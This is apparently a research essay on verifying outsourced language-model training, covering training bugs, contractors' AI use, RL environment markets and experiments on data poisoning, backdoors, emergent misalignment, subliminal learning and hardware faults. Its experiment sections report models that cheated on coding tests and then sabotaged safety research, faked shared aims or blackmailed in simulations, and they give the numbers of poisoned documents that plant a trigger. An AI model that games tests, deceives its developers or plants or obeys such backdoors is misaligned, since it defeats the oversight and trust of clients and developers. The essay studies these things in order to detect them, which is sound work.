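Tensor parallelism splits a model's layers across several processors. Each processor needs its own seed to fill its share of the weights with random starting numbers. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a run in which all the processors had the same seed, so they drew the same numbers. The fix was to add each processor's ID number to the shared seed.

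The faulty model still learned, but less well than it should have. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that the team caught the problem only because it was rigorously comparing the model's progress. By then the run had used about 9% of the planned tokens.

This fault is hard to classify because it was in the code. If a client's specification had consisted only of that code, the run would have complied with it, and a verifier who recomputed some of the steps with the same code would have found nothing wrong. The run would count as a deviation only if the specification also stated in words that the starting weights on different processors must be independent. Similarly, Anthropic's reward code ran as written but broke a rule stated elsewhere.

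SmolLM3's run had also been slowing down. The data loader, the program that feeds examples to the processors, was building an index that grew with every step, and the team replaced it with an established alternative. A provider might well consider this routine maintenance and not mention it, but a client who had specified the order of the data would want to know, because the loader determines the order in which examples arrive.

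The seed bug was discovered because it made the model worse at things the team was measuring. The exposed reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI had no such visible effect and lasted through the training of finished models.

### From in-house runs to outsourced ones

Each of these developers had access to its own run, but none promptly compared what the code did with what somebody had intended it to do. Anthropic, for example, had the logs of all the affected models. This should worry clients who plan to rely on a right to see the provider's logs.

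Outsourcing makes that comparison harder. Anthropic had to communicate its intention to the people who built the environments, but the insurer has to write its intention into a contract, and the provider then has to convey it through its engineers to whoever writes the grader. The insurer may also not have thought to prohibit the grader from seeing the model's reasoning. In that case, a grader that sees it complies with the specification, and the insurer has no ground for complaint.

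An outside provider would also have different incentives from Hugging Face, which wanted a good model, paid for the restart itself, and had no client to hide the bug from. A provider working for a fixed price that found the same bug after a trillion tokens would have to either pay for the lost work or deliver a somewhat weaker model to a client who has nothing to compare it with. The provider might be honest about the bug, but it would have a financial reason to hide it.

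On the other hand, a provider that runs the same fine-tuning recipe for hundreds of clients has probably met its common bugs already, whereas the developers in these cases were building new environments or working with less proven code. SmolLM3's loader problems ended when the team switched to a well-established one. I expect a standard job on a mature service to go wrong less often than a frontier RL run, although there are no figures to confirm this. But an unnoticed fault in shared code reaches every client, much as Anthropic's error passed from one model to the next.

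These cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate for providers. The 8% is the share of one model's episodes that one fault affected, so it does not measure how many runs have faults. The public knows only about the faults that developers found and chose to publish, and nobody has published a count of the runs that were checked and found clean.

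## What is observed of data and environments bought from contractors

AI developers buy much of their training material from other companies. Staffing companies supply people who write example answers or rate a model's answers, and specialised firms build RL environments. Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI on work they were supposed to do themselves. Nobody has published how much of this work AI tools produce, or how many bought environments are faulty, but studies of similar work give some idea.

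### From the laboratory to the worker

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation (Cox, 2026). Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, organises the work and recruits through a firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. An instruction from OpenAI may therefore pass through two other companies before it reaches the rater. Suppliers also change, and each new one has to learn the client's rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was moving work from Scale AI to newer suppliers, including Mercor.

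Sometimes the instructions are the problem. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. If two rules conflict, no rating can follow both, and a rating that was correct under one version of the guidelines may violate a later one.

A worker's tasks can also change from what the job description says. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces The Guardian's reporting, describes a woman named Sawyer who rated output from Google's AI products. She began by checking meeting summaries and ended up only flagging violent and sexual material, which neither her job title nor the description had mentioned. A client who wanted trained moderators would have got someone hired for different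 work.

The worker may not be the person the supplier hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for data-work platforms, including CrowdGen, Prolific and Scale AI's Outlier. Suppose the insurer orders 1,000 sample replies from experienced claims handlers. If some of the handlers have sold their accounts, the supplier's records will still attribute all 1,000 replies to approved people.

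### The ban on AI tools in OpenAI's projects

A week after the Project Lily story, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on contractors across several OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people. Under internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI to review, write feedback or write comments. The ban includes AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. This is a better rule than "human-written", which would leave a worker unsure whether grammar checkers are allowed. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

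Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many dashes) and work finished very quickly. They have to judge the overall pattern, and they are not allowed to tell the worker what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their use of AI. They are also not allowed to use detection software such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable.

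Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said people had lost their jobs over AI use. One said colleagues use AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. I give the admission more weight than the dismissals, because a reviewer may only have suspected AI use. Cox's report therefore establishes that people broke the rule, but three anonymous contractors are too few to show how often this happens among thousands.

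Some signs on the reviewers' list are more reliable than others. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran an online survey about drones with 250 participants and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and timing. Participants who appeared to have used AI took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, although the difference could be due to chance. A reviewer who looks for fast work may therefore catch careless people instead of AI users. Judging the writing by eye worked better. In 80% of the cases that two human raters suspected, the pasting records or the participant's admission also pointed to AI. Xu and Malkin think this worked mainly because people weren't yet trying to hide their AI use.

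When a worker only picks the better of two answers and writes nothing, speed is the only one of these signs that helps, and the same is true for detecting sabotage. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of others were rating too. A client can catch some of this by giving the same pair of answers to several people, because someone who chooses at random agrees with any other rater only about half the time. This check could miss a worker who passes the question to a good language model, which Mercor's contracts prohibit, because that worker may agree with the others very well.

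### How much supposedly human work involves AI

Early estimates of how often crowd workers used ChatGPT were high. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers collected 46 summaries from 44 people. The AI-text detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on human and ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts, and it was 99% accurate in testing.

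The detector classified 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Keystroke records gave some support, since the detector classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But with so few summaries, even the lower estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 45%. ChatGPT also summarises easily and people find summarising tedious, so workers may be less tempted to use AI for other tasks.

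A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models. Asking workers not to use AI, and adding obstacles such as disabled pasting, cut this by about half. However, summaries from workers asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords. A client who pays for human work and scores it for quality may therefore give better scores to the people who break the rule.

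Suspected AI use varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin used recordings and participants' own admissions to identify suspected AI use by 83.7% of participants on MTurk, but only 8% on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. When they asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI, they detected no use. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used AI, so their figures for AI use count only suspected cases.

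Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly against the times of their 712,930 submissions. A language model then judged whether the ChatGPT exchanges had helped with the work, and its judgments agreed well with those of humans on a sample of 100. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one.

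The top 5% of workers (21 people) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even so, judging from the figures, these 21 had help with only about one submission in 18, so a client who spot-checks a few pieces from each worker would probably miss most of them. Sehgal and colleagues recommend collecting evidence about each worker across many studies.

These numbers also help to interpret what Cox's contractors told him. If 5% of a workforce of 10,000 used AI regularly, that would be 500 people, and their colleagues could see it constantly even if it affected only a small share of the work.

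Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. They paid for all 60 where the instructions had visibly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't examine. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers reported having seen AI-written responses, but only 38.6% of those 44 had rejected submissions over it.

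The 1% could be too low, because 76.5% of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month and the study had no records of that use. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the study was a regular ChatGPT user. I would not apply it to AI developers' projects. Academic surveys are mostly short and often ask for opinions, while a developer may want a long expert answer, which is more tempting to hand to a chatbot. But Mercor actively looks for violations, and most researchers on Prolific apparently don't.

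### The contractors' side

The contractor who lost their job told Cox that they "just needed a little boost" and did not enjoy the work. Pay and pressure are the more familiar explanations. Sawyer had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. When a job depends on how many tasks someone finishes, taking the time to reread the guidelines can put that job at risk.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier offered rates below the minimum wage in several countries, with lower pay during onboarding and perhaps none in some cases. Workers learn what the client wants during onboarding, so a supplier that doesn't pay for that time gives them a reason to skim the material.

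But not everyone is badly paid. A freelance journalist who rates chats for Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour and called the income "incredibly helpful". Project Lily reportedly pays over $50. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Pay may still matter, since better-paid tasks may be harder, but a client probably can't solve the problem just by raising the rate. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial with about 3,000 participants that runs until the end of the year and should help to separate these causes.

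Supervisors may not enforce the ban consistently either. In a press article quoted by the forum user Infrapink, a former Outlier team leader recalls that management wavered between tolerating AI use and banning it. He says he had used AI illicitly himself before he was promoted to a job that included catching others. This is one anonymous man's second-hand account, but it describes how a client's rule could lapse even when every worker understands it.

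### The market for RL environments

Most of what outsiders know about the trade in RL environments comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI. Laboratories first ordered mathematics and coding tasks. They now increasingly want office tasks too, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records in a copy of a commercial program, a category that would include work in the insurer's simulated claims system.

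A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so sellers also offer the same environment to several laboratories, and any fault in it reaches every laboratory that buys it.

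The people interviewed agreed that the most important requirement is resistance to reward hacking. One startup founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up the solution or find it in later versions of the code that the builder forgot to remove.

Buyers also look at how often a model succeeds at a task. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, and a task that nobody ever solves may be impossible. Several people therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This filter is rough, because a sound task with a true success rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes in 64 attempts, and about an 8% chance in 128. Having another person solve the task without seeing the answer is a good second check, because it can keep a hard but possible task from being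 rejected.

But the success rate can't show whether the model cheated. If the intended solution is broken but the model can trick the grader in 5% of its attempts, the task looks ideal, and training then rewards the trick. Somebody has to read the successful attempts to detect this. Wright (2026), who works on RL for Google's Gemini models, complains in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that sellers don't read the records of these attempts and don't employ experts in the subject. She warns that a broken environment can make the model worse.

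One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" builds buggy website copies with AI-written code, and that many environments are useless as a result. Another worried that the contractors who write the tasks might be "just using LLMs", the same problem that Mercor has with its raters.

Neither source gives a failure rate. Everyone quoted also takes part in the market, which may bias their accounts. The founders who call quality control the main difficulty sell it as a service, and researchers may be more likely to remember the environments that wasted their time. The closest figure to a failure rate is still Anthropic's count of flagged environments in its own training.

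Founders of companies that sell environments told Barber and Denain that they can't easily tell whether a client uses an environment for RL or to collect good solutions for the model to imitate. A client collecting solutions can read each one and discard those that cheat before training, but in RL the grader's score goes straight into the next update. A seller who assumes the client is collecting solutions may therefore deliver a grader that is too weak for RL.

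## Experiments on how much a small change in training matters

A weak grader or a batch of machine-written examples may spoil a model or make no noticeable difference. To find out which, researchers train models that differ in one respect and compare how they behave. They can measure the size of a deviation by the number of examples or steps that differ from the specification, or by the numerical difference between weights. In the experiments so far, these measures have been poor predictors of how much the finished model's behavior changes.

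Researchers ran the training themselves in nearly all of these experiments. A few experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so there the researchers were in a client's position.

### A few hundred altered documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers, mainly from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each combination of settings.

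The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 altered documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. These results suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of altered documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

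Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers used OpenAI's service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model did so more than 80% of the time once the data included somewhere between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ordinary tests would not have revealed much, since a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, scored almost the same on standard benchmarks as the clean version.

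A simple backdoor is probably easy to teach, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model goes through.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

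Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they built matching datasets of correct and incorrect answers, fine-tuned GPT-4o on each and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. All the incorrect datasets caused misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which an inspector is more likely to overlook, had a slightly stronger effect than blatantly wrong advice.

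This effect requires a much larger share of the data than a backdoor does. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold, with GPT-4o's accuracy and safety both dropping sharply at 10% incorrect data.

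Any such threshold depends on how the researchers test the model. At 5% incorrect data, the misalignment score OpenAI measured was still zero, but an internal pattern associated with malicious characters had already become more active. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the misalignment could return when the prompt resembled the insecure training data.

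### Environments that reward cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in faulty coding environments also misbehaved in other settings. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and changed only the environment between runs.

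The training environment had 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. In one version the model could pass the tests by cheating, and in the other the researchers closed the loopholes. Training took only 24 steps of four problems each, and the researchers repeated it five times per condition. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated office scenarios. Models that never learned to cheat did not change in this way.

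Jose and Stastny removed most of the harm with an even smaller change. They added a short passage to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Someone tidying up an environment's prompts could delete such a passage without realising that it mattered. But the passage may not work for every model, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

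This set-up made cheating unusually likely, because the tests were wrong and the prompt contained hints about the loopholes. The results from more ordinary tasks are milder. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment questions, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. *Countdown-Code* (2026), an open testbed for studying reward hacking, also found that cheating carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

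### Data from a different model

A provider could replace some of the specified examples with text from another language model. Even if every replacement looks harmless, the text can pass on traits of the model that generated it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, for example, cats, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often outputs "cat".

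Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student are the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models whose training histories differed in known ways. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
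|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that skills, as well as preferences, can pass between copies of the same model. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points after it trained on 11,000 answers that a skilled teacher gave to general instructions. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing.

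The fine-tuning method can also decide the outcome. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains a small add-on whose "rank" determines its capacity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and was weak when the rank was very low or very high. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about rank. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the most. When trained on the same 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time and a rank-1 student 87% of the time. They reported each method at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so the 87% is closer to a maximum than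 a typical value.

A client of a managed service may not know which method the provider uses. Nief and colleagues studied open models partly because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

### Faulty machines and new random seeds

Processors sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during the training of Gemini. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures and investigates how such faults affect a model.

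They obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for this kind of fault, paired each with a healthy machine, and ran identical training on both. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the fault. When they trained models from scratch, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the correct ones, but the training error looked almost identical to that on the healthy machines.

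They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. For comparison with the faulty machines, they trained another copy on a healthy machine with the data in a different random order. On a set of mathematics questions, the new order changed 57% of the answers, although accuracy only rose from 37% to 39%. None of the faulty machines changed a larger share of the answers to these questions.

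One machine, Node 6, did ruin a model. During fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, the training error rose sharply near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong. In an earlier test, Node 6's largest gradient error was only 0.4% of the gradient's size. Node 11's largest was 5.1%, yet its model for the same task was about as accurate as the healthy machine's.

Later studies injected faults deliberately and also found that the effects varied widely. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026), faults in models with up to 1.3 billion weights caused anything from harmless noise to lasting changes in the weights. Recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious prevented most of the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that whether damage lasts depends partly on where the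 fault occurs. Errors in the calculation that determines which earlier words the model attends to were particularly persistent.

Healthy runs also differ from each other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, only the random seed changed, which gave every run different starting weights and different batches. Accuracy was very similar across seeds, except for two outliers among the largest models, which both had sudden jumps in training error.

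The individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and runs with different seeds scored only about 0.5. If the insurer trained its model twice with different seeds, the two models could be equally accurate and still decide some claims differently. The models in the study are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may agree more.

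### When the change happens

Souly and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the altered data appears in training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, placing the altered examples at the start, at the end or evenly throughout. Spreading them evenly worked best, though putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Putting them at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

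The learning rate could reverse this. When it fell steadily towards the end of the run, as it does in many schedules, altered examples placed last had little effect because each step barely moved the weights. With only 20 altered examples, placing them first worked better than placing them last, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Data used late in training can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code on correct code, and after 35 small steps its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. They advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. The results from the faulty machines also suggest that later changes matter more, since two other models had similar jumps in training error in the middle of fine-tuning and recovered.

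But changing the schedule does not necessarily undo the effect of bad data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning job and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and was better aligned.

### Why a little data can outweigh a large numerical difference

Altered examples all push the weights in roughly the same direction, and if their trigger appears nowhere else in the data, no clean example directly pushes back. Random errors push in different directions and partly cancel. In an idealised case where every push is the same size, 10,000 random pushes move the weights about as far as 100 pushes in a single direction (the square root of 10,000), so 250 pushes in a single direction move them about 2.5 times as far as the 10,000 random ones.

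In real training, though, each step depends on the one before, so a tiny early error can change all the later steps. This is probably why the weights on the faulty machines drifted so far. But the runs with different seeds show that many different sets of weights work about equally well, so a large distance between two models' weights doesn't mean that one model is worse.

Emergent misalignment probably also occurs because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate the malicious characters, including their other habits. A small amount of training can then have a broad effect because it strengthens behaviour the model had already learned. RL also produced emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a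 score carries far less information than a written example.

### What to expect in the insurer's order

Some of the insurer's possible deviations have a fairly close counterpart in these experiments.

| Deviation | How much of the run differs | Likely effect | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 altered claims teach a backdoor | 0.02% of the examples | Wrong approvals when the phrase appears, little change otherwise | Souly and colleagues |
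| The grader ignores the written explanation | Every scored attempt | Poor or missing explanations, perhaps wider dishonesty | Jose and Stastny |
| A copy of the starting model writes the general data | 15% of the examples | Small, unless that copy has an unwanted trait | Feng and colleagues |
| The claims arrive in a new random order | All of the first 8,000 steps | Similar accuracy, different decisions on some claims | van der Wal and colleagues |
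| A processor miscalculates | Possibly a few steps | Usually none, occasionally a ruined model | Ma and colleagues |

The shuffled run, in which the provider mixes the safety examples in from the start, is harder to predict. The backdoors faded under later clean data, which supports the insurer's plan to put the safety examples last. But in the shuffled run those examples continue to the final step, and spreading examples evenly had the strongest effect of the arrangements Souly and colleagues tried. The shuffled model might therefore refuse harmful requests better than the insurer fears. The comparison is loose, because learning to refuse harmful requests in general is much broader than learning to react to one phrase. The insurer could test this by training small versions of both runs with several seeds each and checking whether the results differ more between schedules than between seeds.

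If the learning rate stays level after step 8,000 instead of falling, the last phase of training should influence the model more. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number of altered examples needed fell from 90 to 20. The same deviation might strengthen the effect of the insurer's safety examples, and of any sabotaged ones among them.

Repeating 12,800 safety examples ten times is probably worse than using 128,000 different ones. In subliminal learning, Feng and colleagues found that extra passes over a small dataset did not have the same effect as new examples. Tang and colleagues found that reusing examples hurt much less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its finished text. A few hundred reused samples then gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. The insurer's examples are finished text, so Feng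 and colleagues' result is closer to this case.

Starting from the wrong model could matter most in the RL phase. When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward wrong answers, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the starting model made no meaningful difference.

### How fine a check has to be

A verifier can at most use a tolerance for differences in the weights to check whether a difference is larger than permitted hardware would produce. Differences below the tolerance aren't necessarily harmless, since a run with a few hundred altered examples could stay within it. Two honest runs with different seeds could also differ by more than the tolerance.

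Sampling the data also becomes harder if an attacker needs to alter a fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 altered documents, the verifier has to inspect about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. In the experiments with models trained from scratch, that would be about 85,000 documents for the smallest model and 1.8 million for the largest, if clean documents were as long as the altered ones. The verifier would have to sample about 84,000 of the insurer's 2.56 million examples to have the same chance of finding at least one of 90 altered ones.

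Reading that many examples is rarely practical, but if the insurer supplied them, a program can easily compare each one the provider loaded with the original and flag even a single changed character. This doesn't work for data that the provider or a subcontractor wrote, because there is no original to compare it with.

The same applies to an environment's prompts, where one missing passage may change how the model behaves outside that environment. A program can compare the prompts with the specified text word for word. The verifier must inspect the grader more closely, but the grader is usually one piece of code that scores every attempt, so the verifier can test it directly instead of sampling thousands of results.

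## What tests of the delivered model can show

A program can compare the provider's data and prompts with the specified ones only if the provider hands them over. Many clients receive only the model, or only the right to send it questions. They can measure how well it does its job, but a model that decides 95% of the test claims correctly could have come from the specified run or from any of several cheaper ones. Two theoretical results suggest that no test of a finished model can fully establish how it was trained. Narrower tests can still show that a model was trained on particular data, and sometimes in what order.

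### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved later by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Whoever holds a secret key can work out the necessary changes. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so a tester with unlimited computing power might still succeed.)

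The theorem has two versions, which differ in how much the tester can see. Both concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption | What the tester cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to any questions it asks | Any classifier | Digital signatures are secure | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
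| The whole model, its training data and the random numbers behind it | Random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Certain problems about lattices (for the former) or hidden patterns in random graphs (for the latter) are hard to solve | Tell the model from a clean one |

Few people doubt the assumption in the first row, because digital signatures protect software updates and bank transfers. The result in the second row is stronger, but it covers only simple models that pass the data through randomly chosen functions and learn how to weight the outputs. It does not prove that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a language model whose weights the insurer can inspect.

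In the stronger version, the provider runs the specified procedure on the specified data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data would not reveal the tampering. The client could supply those numbers itself, as the client in VeriML does with its seed, but somebody would still have to check that the provider used them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this helps only when the client buys only computing power. If the client also relies on the provider's expertise, there may be no standard procedure to check against.

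A backdoor planted through altered training examples is less secure. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels, the desired responses attached to the examples. The attacker's training run teaches the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender who has the weights and enough labelled examples can repeat that training and obtain a copy of the recogniser. A trigger too complex for the defender to learn this way is also too complex for the attacker to teach. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the paper's proof.

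However, the proof assumes the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the saboteur altered 500 claims, the insurer might need hundreds of claims that set off the backdoor, or perhaps far fewer if the trigger is as simple as a fixed phrase. The insurer would probably have none until someone was caught committing the fraud.

### Different data, same weights

The second result comes from research on "unlearning", in which a model's owner removes the influence of someone's data after that person withdraws permission to use it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights can't prove the owner has done this, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

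A training step uses the average gradient of a batch, so different batches can produce the same update. Suppose a model has a single weight. A batch whose two examples have gradients 2 and 4 gives the same average as a batch with gradients 1 and 5, even if the batches share no examples. If an owner can find such a substitute for every batch that contained the withdrawn data, the same weights could also have come from training without that data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the procedure, because the weights alone can't show whether the data was used.

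A substitute may exist that no one can find, because a real model has billions of weights and the averages have to match for all of them at once. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that current methods don't match the gradients closely enough, which makes the forgeries easy to detect. In theory, infinitely many matching batches may exist if examples can contain any real numbers, but a forger needs examples made of values that real data can take.

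That reply helps a verifier who has the batches and checkpoints. A client with only the final weights can't check any individual step, so Thudi and colleagues' conclusion still applies.

### Mistakes and savings are easier to find

Both results matter most when a provider sets out to deceive. An engineer who loads the wrong file by mistake does not also create a secret key, and a provider who skips training to save money has little reason to spend more searching for data that would explain the result. The theorems also limit only what a good test result can prove. A bad result is still evidence of a fault, for example if the insurer's model answers requests that the safety examples were meant to teach it to refuse.

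Some of the cheapest shortcuts are also the easiest to detect. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes providers who might claim to run the client's fine-tuned model but use the original model or a smaller imitation, or who might return stored answers to repeated questions. A client who can reach the model only through the provider's service has to repeat its tests from time to time, because each result applies only to the model used that day.

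### Marked examples

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes vTune, in which the client hides a recognisable pattern in its own data and later looks for it in the model. First, a language model writes two phrases that fit the dataset, a trigger and a signature. The client copies a few of its examples, adds the trigger to the end of each copied question and puts the signature at the start of each answer. It shuffles these copies into the data and sends everything to the provider. When the model comes back, the client asks it the marked questions and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

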